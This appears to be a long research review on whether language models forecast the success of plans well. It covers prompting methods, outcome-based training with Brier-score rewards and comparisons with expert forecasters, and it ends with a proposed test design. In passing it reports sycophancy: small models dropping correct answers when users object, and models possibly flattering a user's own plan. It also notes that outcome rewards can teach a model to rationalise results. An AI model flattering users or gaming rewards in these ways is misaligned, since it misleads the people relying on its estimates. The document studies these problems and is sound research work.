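This example uses invented figures, and no model produced the answers. A founder wants to sell appointment software to dental practices and hopes to have 200 paying customers within two years. A dental chain has already signed a contract. As in the earlier example, 10% of similar ventures succeed and a signed contract triples the odds, so the right estimate is 25%.

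Given the plain prompt, a model might discuss the contract, the demand for such software and the founder's experience. If it never considers a base rate and in effect starts from even odds, the contract raises its estimate to 75%.

"Base rate first" gives the model a better starting point only if it has the right figure. If it starts from 10%, it reaches 25%. But it might instead recall that 40% of new businesses survive for some number of years, which is a different outcome from winning 200 customers. The contract would then raise the estimate from 40% to 67%. That is barely lower than the plain answer, and the founder may trust it more because it includes a statistic.

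Suppose the model does a premortem of Klein's type. It might suggest that practices can't move their patient records, that the founder has no time for sales, or that the chain cancels after a trial period. The last suggestion leads the founder to reread the contract, which allows cancellation after three months. If contracts like that are only 1.5 times as common among successful ventures as among unsuccessful ones, the contract is weaker evidence than it first seemed.

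| Prompt | Starting odds | Weight of the contract | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 to 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Base rate first, right figure | 1 to 9 | 3 | 25% |
| Base rate first, wrong figure | 2 to 3 | 3 | 67% |
| Premortem | 1 to 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Premortem and right base rate | 1 to 9 | 1.5 | 14% |

The premortem reveals a real weakness in the contract that the founder can try to negotiate away, but the estimate is still far too high. The base rate corrects most of that error without providing any information about the contract.

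Most reasons a premortem produces will be less informative than the cancellation clause. Nearly every new software company struggles to find time for sales, so the 10% base rate already reflects that problem, and lowering the estimate because of it would count it twice.

### Results on 100 questions

Schoenegger and colleagues tested the prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The questions came from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, and had answers by the end of December 2024, months after the models' training data ended. One was whether the company X would declare bankruptcy in 2024, and another was whether a French weather station would record a higher average temperature on December 15 than a week earlier.

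The table shows how some of the prompts changed the Brier score compared with the plain prompt. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Prompt | Main analysis | Simpler analysis | Mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency out of 100 | −0.014 | −0.019 | 42.7% |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | −0.016 | 42.8% |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | −0.016 | 43.5% |
| Premortem | −0.008 | −0.013 | 46.9% |
| Repeat the question first | −0.006 | −0.011 | 44.6% |
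| Several reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 | 44.3% |
| Warning about overconfidence | 0.000 | −0.004 | 45.8% |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | +0.025 | 47.6% |

No prompt produced a statistically significant improvement in the main analysis. In the simpler analysis, both base-rate prompts (the first two rows) did, even after a correction for trying so many prompts, but the premortem didn't. The main analysis is more trustworthy because the simpler one treats about 390 answers per prompt as independent, although they come from four models answering the same 100 questions, and the models will often be right or wrong together.

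The main analysis may still understate the evidence for the base-rate prompts, because the published table appears to correct twice for the number of prompts tested. The test statistic for the frequency prompt is −2.56, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. Correcting once for 37 prompts gives 0.13, but the table lists 0.13 as the uncorrected value and 0.77 as the corrected one. The gain isn't significant either way, though 0.13 is much less discouraging. For "base rate first", the data are compatible with an improvement of anywhere from zero to about 0.02.

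A bigger problem is that the improvement may have little to do with base rates. Asking the models to reason step by step helped exactly as much as "base rate first", and repeating the question gave about half that gain. The plain prompt asks for a number alone, and these four models don't reason at length unless asked, so almost any instruction that makes them write something first might help a little. A fairer control prompt would ask for reasoning without mentioning past cases.

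### How much is 0.011?

How much an improvement of 0.011 matters depends on the size of the original error. If every forecast is ten percentage points too high, correcting them all improves the Brier score by 0.01. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested four Claude models on prediction-market questions that postdated the models' training. The models beat a forecaster who always gives the base rate by only 0.024 to 0.033.

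The same gain would be almost worthless for a badly overoptimistic appraisal. If a model gives a plan a 60% chance when the right figure is 10%, lowering the estimate only to 59% would improve its expected Brier score by about 0.01.

The base-rate prompts lowered the average forecast by about 2.5 points, while the premortem raised it by 1.6. These shifts don't show which prompt made the models less biased, because that depends on how many of the 100 events happened. But they suggest that the two-sided premortem wouldn't reliably make an optimistic appraisal more cautious.

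### When more reasoning makes forecasts worse

The Bayesian prompt also asks for a base rate, but it significantly worsened the forecasts. It has the model start with a prior probability from historical data or general knowledge, then update it for each new piece of information about the case. This is close to the odds method a careful appraiser would use.

The prompt also made the forecasts more extreme. They were an average of 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 under the plain prompt. The questions supplied few details, so most of the "new information" had to come from what the models had learned in training. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating the form of Bayesian updating without estimating how strong each piece of evidence was.

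Results from newer models give some support to this. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, showed models a series of experimental results and recorded the models' probability estimates after each one. The models generally changed their estimates by more than the results justified. If each update is too large, a prompt that requests many updates could compound the error.

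### Combining the prompts

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested combinations of the most promising prompts, along with others from published research and from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt writers. They used the same 100 questions and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. None of the 18 new prompts significantly improved accuracy in the main analysis or, after correction, in the simpler one.

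"Base rate first" and step-by-step reasoning each improved the score by 0.011 when used alone, but together they made no difference. Combining the two base-rate prompts improved the score by 0.004 and lowered the average forecast to 38.4%, so the models clearly responded to the request but did not become reliably more accurate. The best combination, a long prompt with both base-rate requests, a premortem, a list of pros and cons and imagined scenarios, improved the score by 0.009.

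The second study is a fairly lenient test because it reused the questions on which these prompts had first looked promising. Gains that disappear under those conditions were probably small or partly due to luck. One prompt, written by expert human forecasters, has the model revise its odds under several hypothetical conditions. It significantly worsened the score, by 0.023.

### Questions without a pitch

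These results only partly answer whether such prompts would improve appraisals of plans, because the questions were short and neutral, with no founder explaining why the venture will succeed. The older models that Li and Rui tested used base rates well when a description was uninformative and mostly ignored them when it was vivid. Asking for the base rate might therefore help more when a plan comes with a vivid pitch. But it might help less if the model responds to a hopeful user by choosing a flattering reference class.

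Some of the questions, such as whether a weather station will be warmer next week, also have a base rate close to 50%. As with drug trials, a model that ignored the base rate would lose little accuracy, so the prompts had less error to correct than they would with start-ups.

Vivalt's test, which used detailed research plans, is closer to evaluating a plan. A similar request did not reliably help there either, but those models had little bias to correct.

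### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the 38-prompt comparison on current models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports a related attempt, in which a program repeatedly rewrote a forecasting prompt to improve it. The model's performance barely changed between prompts.

Igoe and colleagues gave models the right base rate instead of asking them for one. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and an open model on biological hypotheses, such as whether a drug reduces a gene's activity in a type of cancer cell. They chose the hypotheses so that half were true. When the models weren't told this, their probabilities were too low on average. The two leading models ranked true hypotheses above false ones about 74% to 75% of the time, but their Brier scores were no better than if they had always answered 50%.

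Telling the models to start from a prior of 50% modestly improved their calibration but made their rankings worse. A user who adds a base rate to a prompt may therefore get estimates closer to the right level but less sensitive to differences between plans. The 50% prior was artificial, though, and a base rate that fits what the model knows about the field might harm the rankings less.

### "Could you be wrong?"

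Another approach is to question the model after it has answered. Hills (2025) suggests in *Could you be wrong* that models can produce many objections and counterexamples that they leave out of their first answer. Hills compares the follow-up question "could you be wrong?" to a premortem, since both are ways to look for reasons a judgment might fail.

The most relevant of the paper's three examples is the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people offered more options are less likely to choose or to be satisfied. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) explained the effect, gave evidence for it and advised how to avoid it, but didn't mention that an analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect of nearly zero. When asked the follow-up question, it immediately raised the controversy.

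In the other examples, GPT-4o paired "home" with Sara and "office" with John, and answered a medical question about an invented organ. When asked whether it could be wrong, it identified the gender stereotype and said the disease appeared to be fictional. Hills ran each case more than ten times with similar results, and found comparable results with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

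These demonstrations don't measure accuracy. All three first answers had a known flaw, so it's unclear how often asking "Could you be wrong?" would make a model doubt a good answer. The risk is serious because the small open models in Yang and colleagues' sycophancy tests dropped about half of their correct answers when a user objected. The question is gentler than an objection, but a lower estimate after it could still reflect deference to the user more than better reasoning.

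A proper test would ask a model the follow-up question after both good and bad forecasts, and score its estimates from before and after the question. It could also score the average of the two. Hills cites an experiment in which people made an estimate, considered why it might be wrong, and then made a second. The benefit came from combining the two estimates.

### Can a model predict what its forecast will depend on?

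A premortem is most useful if it identifies the issues that matter to the appraisal. Reber, Reber and colleagues tested something close to this in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026). They define a crux as a factual question on which a model's forecasts disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion. To find cruxes, they had a model forecast the same event many times and compared the written reasoning in pairs.

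They used 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, with about 30 forecasts each, and 59 American college basketball games, with nine forecasts each. For the Metaculus events, they also asked GPT-5.4 to name the cruxes in advance, using 11 different prompts. One prompt was a premortem, which asked it to imagine that the consensus forecast had turned out badly wrong, first because it was too high and then because it was too low.

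Reber and colleagues took 25 predicted and 25 actual cruxes for each event, grouped those about the same thing, and measured the share of groups that contained both kinds. For Metaculus, the share was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% when they shuffled the labels "predicted" and "actual" at random. For basketball, the figures were 13.4% and 39.2%.

The predictions therefore matched the real disagreements less often than chance. Chance here is the shuffled figure, the overlap expected if both lists were random samples from the same pool of cruxes. Two lists with nothing in common would score zero. The result means that the predicted and real lists differed systematically, not that the model would have done better by naming issues at random.

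For example, one Metaculus question asked whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy. GPT-5.4 predicted that forecasts would depend on whether the airline kept enough cash. The actual forecasts also differed over how much weight to give the recent bankruptcy of Spirit Airlines, a similar company. GPT-5.4 had not predicted that comparison, which is a small piece of outside view.

GPT-5.4 saw only the question, while the forecasting model could search the web, so GPT-5.4 was less likely to think of Spirit. This can't explain the basketball result, where the model predicting the cruxes had read all the scouting reports behind the forecasts. Asking for more specific cruxes narrowed the basketball gap by about a third. The study pooled the answers to all 11 prompts, so it doesn't show how well the premortem did.

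Comparing repeated forecasts is a limited check on appraisals. If a model overlooks the failure rate of similar plans every time, its forecasts won't differ on that point, so the missing base rate will never appear as a crux. The method also counts every crux equally, regardless of how much it would move the forecast. Reber and colleagues cite a separate test, CruxBench, which measures how far the answer to a model's chosen question moves a prediction market. Even the strongest model scored 0.016 bits, only slightly better than the 0.007 for picking a moment at random.

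### Checking a plan against past failures

Imagined failures may be more useful when they are based on a record of real ones. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PreFlect*, built such a record for AI agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions such as searching the web and reading files. They had an agent attempt each practice task three times and kept the tasks with both successes and failures. A model then compared the attempts to work out which planning mistakes had caused the failures.

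After merging similar mistakes and removing narrow ones by hand, they had a catalogue of three: failing to check an answer against every condition in the task, choosing an unsuitable tool, and checking sources too superficially. Before acting on a new plan, the agent compares it with the catalogue and revises the plan if necessary. The agent can also make a new plan partway through, which it checks the same way.

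The main test was GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require browsing the web, reading documents and reasoning through several steps. All versions below used GPT-4.1.

| Version | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 76 | 46.1% |
| Checks plans without the catalogue | 83 | 50.3% |
| Uses the catalogue but can't replan partway | 85 | 51.5% |
| Full system | 96 | 58.2% |

Without the catalogue, an agent that looked for faults in advance solved only seven more tasks than the ordinary agent, about the same gain as two older methods in which the agent reviews its work after acting. The full system, with the catalogue, solved another 13. Each version attempted each task once, so luck could account for part of these differences, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved with the full system, from 50.3% to 59.4%. The extra checking raised the cost of the GPT-4.1 run by about 18%.

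*SIMMER* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a prompt that has a model work through a structured set of checks before it writes a plan. Over 100 tasks, GPT-5.4's plans had an average of about 1.5 fewer failures. Irreversible failures fell by about a third, from an average of 0.55 per plan.

Both studies measure whether a plan improves, which is the purpose of Klein's premortem, but not whether a model can judge the plan's chances of success. Wang and colleagues' check found a serious error in 74% of plans, so finding one is weak evidence that a plan will fail. The catalogue describes common mistakes but doesn't record how often plans containing each one failed. Counting those failures across a representative set of past attempts would give the agent a base rate of failure for each mistake.

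## Training and retrieval for calibrated forecasts

Besides changing the prompt, developers can train the model itself to forecast better by having it predict thousands of events and rewarding it for accuracy.

In outcome-based training, the model receives a question and news from before a chosen date, reasons about the question and outputs a probability. The reward is the negative Brier score, calculated once the event has resolved, so a smaller error earns a higher reward. The model answers each question several times, and training makes the reasoning behind its better-scoring answers more likely.

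### Why this rewards honest probabilities

Let q be the true probability of an event, given what the model knows, and p the probability that the model states. If the event happens, the reward is −(1 − p)², and if it doesn't, the reward is −p². The expected reward is therefore

−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p²

= −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The model's answer affects only the first term of the second line, which reaches its maximum of zero when p equals q. The model therefore scores best on average by stating the true probability. That is why, in the earlier example where one plan in ten succeeded, a forecaster who gave every plan 10% scored better than one who gave every plan 60%.

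Preference training rewards the forecasts that raters prefer. If they like an answer of 60% best, the model learns to say 60%, regardless of how many of the plans later succeed.

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one trains a model for accuracy but not calibration, and will probably make it overconfident. If a tenth of ventures succeed, such a model could always answer "failure" and be right 90% of the time. The reward wouldn't train it to distinguish a 2% chance of success from a 40% one.

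Even with the right reward, a widely used training method called GRPO can bias a model's forecasts. It compares each answer's reward with the average for that question, then divides the difference by the spread of the rewards. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and the model answers 0% once and 20% once. Both answers are ten percentage points off, so training should favour neither. When the event doesn't happen, the 0% answer scores better by 0.04. When it does happen, the 20% answer scores better by 0.36. The first case is nine times as common, so the two effects would cancel out on average. But dividing by the spread makes both differences the same size, and because the 0% answer scores better nine times out of ten, the model drifts towards it.

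Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observed this effect in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. The share of their model's forecasts within ten percentage points of 0% or 100% was 39.3% with the division and 7.9% without it. The model trained without the division sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, and they later added penalties for such text.

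### What outcome training has achieved

Turtel and colleagues trained a small model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, where people bet money on events, and on 100,000 more written by a program. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because a second pass would have taught it the answers. Two later studies used questions built from news reports. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a larger model on 5,120 of them, and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a third model on 7,076. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

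| Model | Test questions | Brier score before and after | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
| Qwen3-32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 965 from news reports | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.057 |

The question sets differ in difficulty, so the rows can't be compared. Before training, Qwen3-32B did barely better than always answering 50%, and afterward it beat a version seven times its size. The DeepSeek model, whose final score combines seven forecasts per question, slightly outperformed OpenAI's o1 (0.202) but was well behind the Polymarket price (0.151).

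The third study also compared five scoring rules that all reward honest probabilities in theory. The Brier score produced the best ranking of events, and a logarithmic score produced the best calibration. Most of the comparison used a single training run per rule, so small differences may be due to chance.

Those three models were given their news. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for evidence as well as forecast. It forecast each of 1,028 Polymarket events at several dates, and for each forecast it could read only articles published by that date. It improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on a version of the Brier score that adds up the errors over all possible answers. Giving every answer the same probability scores 0.771.

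Ye and colleagues divide a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, caused by evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, caused by misjudging the evidence it had. For example, a model has an information gap if it never looks up how often cafés close, and a reporting gap if it finds the rate but ignores it. To see which gap training had narrowed, they gave trained and untrained models each other's evidence to forecast from. Training had improved both how the models searched for evidence and how they judged it.

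None of this work used plans. The questions, such as whether the United States would suspend its tariffs on India by a certain date, came from prediction markets and news reports. Those in the scoring-rule study resolved within 7 to 90 days. Wen and colleagues' training on research ideas is closer to evaluating plans, but their system only picked the better of two ideas, and it could do this without learning how often ideas succeed.

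### Three difficulties in training forecasters

In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue for training on a much larger scale and describe the obstacles. Their proposals are mostly untested.

A single outcome is a very noisy estimate of an event's probability. If an event had a 10% chance, its outcome (0 or 1) is off by either 10 or 90 points. The average over 100 similar events is typically within three points, but many important events have few close parallels. A market price that is five points off is a better estimate than one outcome but a worse one than the average of a hundred. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest training on market prices when similar events are rare and on outcomes when they are plentiful. A model trained only on prices would also be unlikely to become more accurate than the market.

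Models also know how older events ended, so they can score well on questions about them from memory. Lee and colleagues suggest using facts that models remember badly, such as which of two products released at the same time sold better. They also propose inventing news articles that, for example, report a successful rocket launch as a failure, so that the model has to rely on what it reads.

A yes-or-no forecast can earn a high reward without good reasoning, because an unjustified 99% scores very well whenever the event happens. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise it. Lee and colleagues propose also rewarding sound reasoning and correct answers to related questions. For a forecast about a start-up, one such question might be whether its first customer will renew.

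The reward may also need changing for open-ended questions, where the model must give both an answer and its confidence in it. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that the Brier score worked better with an extra reward for correct answers. The paper suggests this is because the Brier score barely changes with the answer when the model's confidence is low, so it does little to reward finding a better one.

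### How models compare with expert forecasters

In July 2025, models were still clearly worse than experts at forecasting. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models 464 questions from Metaculus. The best, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135 but did significantly worse than a group of experts. Lu estimated that models would match the experts before May 2027 if they kept improving at the same rate.

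AI systems seem to have caught up with superforecasters in 2026. ForecastBench compares the two on questions from prediction markets and on questions about data series, such as share prices. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One from Cassi AI was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on data questions in May. The institute notes that data questions suit language models because answering them involves looking up data and establishing base rates.

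Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment owns the Superforecaster trademark, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the forecasts' age becomes less reliable over time.

Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench gives its entrants the current market price along with each market question. By 11 August 2026, 442 entrants had scored worse than that price, and none had beaten it by more than luck could explain. A system can therefore do very well on these questions by staying close to the price, but it has no market price to follow when it evaluates a plan to open a particular café.

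Metaculus hides its experts' forecasts from the AI systems in its tournaments, which makes the comparison cleaner. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, gives the latest scores. A team of ten experts beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be luck (p = 0.935). The experts had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026, when Metaculus compared the teams on 99 questions. In summer 2026, four of the ten experts individually beat every AI system.

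These questions are all about whether something will happen, but appraising a plan means forecasting what will happen if someone carries it out. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on such conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse. The experts Alexander spoke to in November expected gradual improvement but thought models were still behind the top human forecasters on them.

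### Looking up a reference class

A model with a search tool could in principle build a reference class for each plan. It would define success, search for comparable cases, and extract the outcome of each. It would then weight the cases by how closely they resemble the plan and calculate a base rate, the total weight of the successes divided by the total weight of all the cases. Finally, it would adjust the rate for evidence about the plan itself.

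A system can use the weights to settle the choice between a narrow class and a broad one. Suppose the search finds five very similar ventures, of which two succeeded, and 500 loosely similar ones, of which 10% did. The system might treat the broad record as worth 20 close cases. The base rate is then (2 + 20 × 0.10) ÷ (5 + 20), or 16%. A signed contract that triples the odds raises this to 36%, as long as the system didn't choose the five ventures because they had contracts too. The figure of 20 is a judgement, but developers could tune it by checking which value would have best predicted the outcomes of past ventures.

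Existing systems do parts of this. Ye and colleagues' model can run code to estimate base rates from what it finds. Zheng and colleagues' system for clinical trials starts from the result of a similar past trial and adjusts for the differences.

Murphy (2026) tested the value of a base rate more directly in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. The agent searches for up to ten steps while keeping a running summary of its probability, the evidence for and against, and open questions. Murphy tested it on 400 ForecastBench questions, half from prediction markets and half about data series. For the data questions, the prompt could include how often the answer to that type of question had been yes.

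Adding this base rate made almost no difference to the agent's accuracy. Murphy attributes this to the agent finding better data by searching. The base rates were still informative, because a baseline that repeated them had a Brier score of about 0.17 on the data questions, well below the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The agent, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 0.14. Foresight-32B, from the company where Turtel and colleagues developed their training method, did slightly worse than the base rates alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

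A supplied base rate might matter more for evaluating plans than for forecasting share prices, because an agent can look up years of prices for a share but often has no such series for a new venture.

On the market questions, giving the agent the market price improved its forecasts substantially, and averaging several independent runs also helped. Murphy then tried pulling the combined forecast towards 50% when the runs disagreed, but tuning set the size of the pull to zero. This result doesn't test regression towards a class mean, because the class mean may be far from 50%. If a tenth of similar plans succeed, a forecast of 20% should move down towards 10%, and pulling it towards 50% would make it worse.

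### Why plans are harder

News events resolve within weeks, but many plans take years to succeed or fail. If a venture takes five years, a model trained on text up to 2026 can't be rewarded for a forecast about a 2026 venture until 2031, when the model will be long out of date. Ventures from 2015 already have outcomes, but those outcomes may be in the model's training data. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains a model on open questions and rewards it as they resolve, which is practical only when the answers come quickly.

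Lee and colleagues suggest using a later forecast in place of a missing outcome. A forecast made in 2027, using a year of sales figures, could serve as the target for one made in 2026. This works if the later forecasts are right on average. If they are 20 points too optimistic, the model will learn the same bias.

Failed plans also leave fewer records. If ten of 100 ventures succeed, and every success but only one failure in five leaves a trace online, a search will find ten successes and 18 failures, an apparent base rate of 36%. A model trained on the same records would learn the same inflated rate and would appear well calibrated on any test that drew on them. A company register or a funder's full list of grants avoids the problem because it includes every case from the start.

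Some plans never get an outcome because nobody carries them out. If founders drop the ventures that a model rates poorly, its training data will never include which of those would have worked. The period the training data covers also matters. A model trained only on the 2020 launches in Ihlamur and colleagues' Product Hunt study would have greatly overestimated the success of the 2022 launches.

A model could also learn only the base rate. Suppose a fifth of the ventures in a class have a 30% chance of success and the rest have 5%, for an average of 10%. If a model initially gives every venture 60%, lowering every forecast to 10% improves its Brier score by 0.25. Learning to tell the two groups apart improves it by only another 0.01. The first gain would be distinguishable from chance, at two standard errors, after about six resolved ventures, and the second only after about 300. With few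 outcomes, a model might well learn to give every plan the same probability, which corrects the optimism but doesn't help a founder choose between plans.

This didn't happen in the scoring-rule study, where 28.5% of the test events took place. Always answering 28.5% would have scored about 0.204, and the model trained on the Brier score did better, at 0.165. Turtel and colleagues found that training made low probabilities much more common, as expected when most events don't happen. It also raised the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly from 72.5% to 75.1%. But the model already ranked events well before it was trained, and it had recent news about each one. A business plan from an unknown founder may give a model much less information.

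## A proposed test of whether models supply the outside view

No published test seems to show whether a model will bring up the record of similar plans without being asked. Invented plans have no outcomes to check the model's judgment against, and having a model choose between two plans from the same class can't show whether it ignored the base rate, which is the same for both. Forecasting questions have outcomes and require probabilities, but they don't include a founder's argument that the plan will work.

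A direct test would use real plans in their promoters' own words, with outcomes that researchers can look up, and would ask the model for both advice and a probability. Nobody has run the proposed design below, although several researchers have built parts of it.

### Parts that already exist

In business, Tang and Carson come closest because they used real pitch decks with recorded outcomes, although their model gave scores rather than probabilities. Their software also has a component that matches a new application to past deals and adjusts the model's probability by up to 35 points, depending on how those deals turned out. They did not test this component, and the software supplies the record of past deals, so the model doesn't have to.

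Some forecasting systems separate the base rate from later adjustments. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes one that records a base probability first, so researchers can score it separately. The paper reports that agents settled on similar methods for similar questions but chose different data. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) instructs agents to "set the outside view first". Both systems prompt agents for the base rate, so neither can show whether a model would have considered it without being asked.

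Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, varied a starting probability while keeping the evidence fixed. They gave a model an earlier risk estimate, which they had set themselves, and asked it how likely intensive-care patients were to need a ventilator within 24 hours. Raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's estimate by 26.2 points on average. It is hard to say how large the effect should have been, because an old assessment of the same patient may add nothing to newer measurements. It is clearer how a base rate for a class of plans should affect an estimate.

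Zeng and Zhang used five starting values, and the model's estimates moved the wrong way at least once in 29.6% of cases. A test of base rates should also use several values, because an average over two could hide such reversals.

### Collecting the plans

The plans should come from classes with very different base rates. Otherwise, a model pessimistic about everything could look well informed. The table shows some candidate classes, using the Kickstarter projects that Csaszar and colleagues chose, the clinical trials examined by Zheng and colleagues and by Fezzi, and Flyvbjerg's records of transport costs.

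| Plans | Outcome | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter campaigns for software | Reached the funding goal | 12% (2 of 17) |
| Kickstarter campaigns for physical products | Reached the funding goal | 69% (9 of 13) |
| Phase II and III drug trials | Met the main objectives | about 50% |
| Phase III cancer trials | Ran to completion | about 75% |
| Roads | Cost no more than 10% over the estimate | 40% |
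| Rail lines | Cost no more than 57% over the estimate | 80% |

The Kickstarter rates come from only 30 campaigns, so researchers would first need to count many more. They should also sample each class at its natural success rate, unlike Chen and colleagues, who added extra successful founders.

With 200 plans from a class where 10% succeed, the standard error of the observed success rate is

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200) = 0.021, or about 2 points

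If a model's forecasts for these plans average 25%, the 15-point gap is about seven standard errors, so it is almost certainly real. A three-point gap could easily be luck. Halving the standard error would take 800 plans. Classes with very rare successes need far more plans, because at a base rate of 1.9%, 200 plans would include only about four successes.

This calculation assumes that the plans succeed or fail independently, but a recession can cause many ventures to fail at once. Researchers should therefore include plans from several years. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods, because a forecaster who guesses one major event correctly can look skilled on dozens of related questions.

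Paleka and colleagues also warn against comparing Brier scores between classes. A forecaster who gives every plan the base rate scores 0.09 in a class where 10% of plans succeed and 0.25 in a class where half do. Each class's benchmark should therefore be its own base-rate score.

### What the model sees and what it is asked

Each model would see four versions of the material, each in a new conversation so that nothing carries over.

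| Version | What the model sees | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Class only | A description of the class, with no plan | Whether the model knows the base rate |
| Original plan | The plan as its author wrote it | Whether the model supplies a base rate unasked |
| Stated base rate | The same plan with the base rate added | Whether the model uses a rate it is given |
| Persuasive rewrite | The same facts in more compelling prose | Whether style changes the forecast |

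A second reader should check that the rewrite neither adds nor removes facts. If the facts are the same, the forecast should be too. The results may depend on the model, because *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade. The test should therefore include the models that people use for advice.

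The user would present the plan as their own in half of the conversations and as a stranger's in the other half. Testing 200 plans from each of six classes, with three versions of each plan and each version presented both ways, would take 7,200 conversations per model.

A lower forecast for a stranger's plan would suggest sycophancy, but it could also arise because the model takes the perspective of an outside observer. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that models became harder to persuade when they took that perspective. A further condition, in which the user has put their savings into a stranger's plan and hopes that it will work, could help to separate the two explanations.

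The user would first ask an open question such as "What do you think of this plan?" and then ask for the probability of a defined outcome, because asking for the probability first might prompt the model to consider success rates. But a model that has just encouraged a founder might give a number to match its advice, so some conversations should ask only for the probability. Others should ask for the chance of failure, as Cho and Koshiyama did, to check whether the two answers agree.

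*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gives some reason to trust stated probabilities. Smolin and Wilder made 16 different requests about each of 500 cases in three fields, including predicting the results of social science experiments. Some requests were for a probability and others for a decision. For the most capable models, one type of answer predicted the other well, ranking roughly 80% to 95% of pairs correctly. Less capable models were much less consistent. But none of the requests came from a user with a plan to defend, so the proposed test might find a bigger gap between the advice models give and the probabilities they state.

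### Scoring the four signs separately

Human readers would score whether the model names a reference class unasked in its open-ended advice on the original plan. The readers should not know the plan's outcome. They should record the class and any figure separately, because a statement such as "Most start-ups fail" names a class but gives no usable figure.

Researchers would then compare any figure the model gave with the record for the class it named. The class-only version would show whether a model that left out the figure could have supplied it.

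The third sign is whether the base rate moves the forecast. This can be measured as a weight:

weight = change in the log-odds of the forecast ÷ change in the log-odds of the base rate

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose the base rate rises from 10% to 50% and a model's forecast for the same plan rises from 55% to 65%. In log-odds, the base rate rises from −2.20 to 0 and the forecast rises from 0.20 to 0.62. The weight on the base rate is 0.42 ÷ 2.20, or 0.19. A model that gave the base rate full weight would have raised its forecast to about 92%.

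Measuring the weight in percentage points would be misleading. In the earlier example of a signed contract that triples the odds, the right forecast is 25% at a base rate of 10% and 67% at a base rate of 40%. The forecast rises by 42 points when the base rate rises by 30, even though the weight is exactly 1. On the same scale as that weight of 1, the six older models that Li and Rui tested on descriptions of a typical computer scientist had weights of roughly 0.1 to 0.4.

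*Two base rates, two weights* (Shavit, 2026) notes that people who stay too close to a base rate may be giving it too much weight or giving the new evidence too little. The proposed test can also separate these two errors, because changing the base rate while keeping the plan fixed measures only the weight given to the base rate.

Answers of 0% and 100% can't be scored this way because their log-odds are infinite. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) also points out that a model already at 100% can't raise its estimate in response to further support. Models may also stick to round numbers. Researchers should therefore use large changes in the base rate, average several runs, and report how many answers were 0% or 100%.

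The final sign is whether the model's verdict follows from its estimate. The prompt could state that success would return three times the stake and failure would lose it all, so the plan would make money on average only if its chance of success were above one in three. A model that estimates 25% and still recommends the plan on financial grounds is not using its own estimate. The test should score the verdict separately because wording might change it even when the probability stays the same. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tests this with a user who may invest $8,000 in a friend's start-up. Its prompts describe the same odds as either a 60% chance of a good outcome or a 40% chance of not getting one.

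People should judge how encouraging the advice sounds. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models attach higher probabilities than people do to words such as "unlikely". A model used as a judge might therefore read a warning as more hopeful than a founder would.

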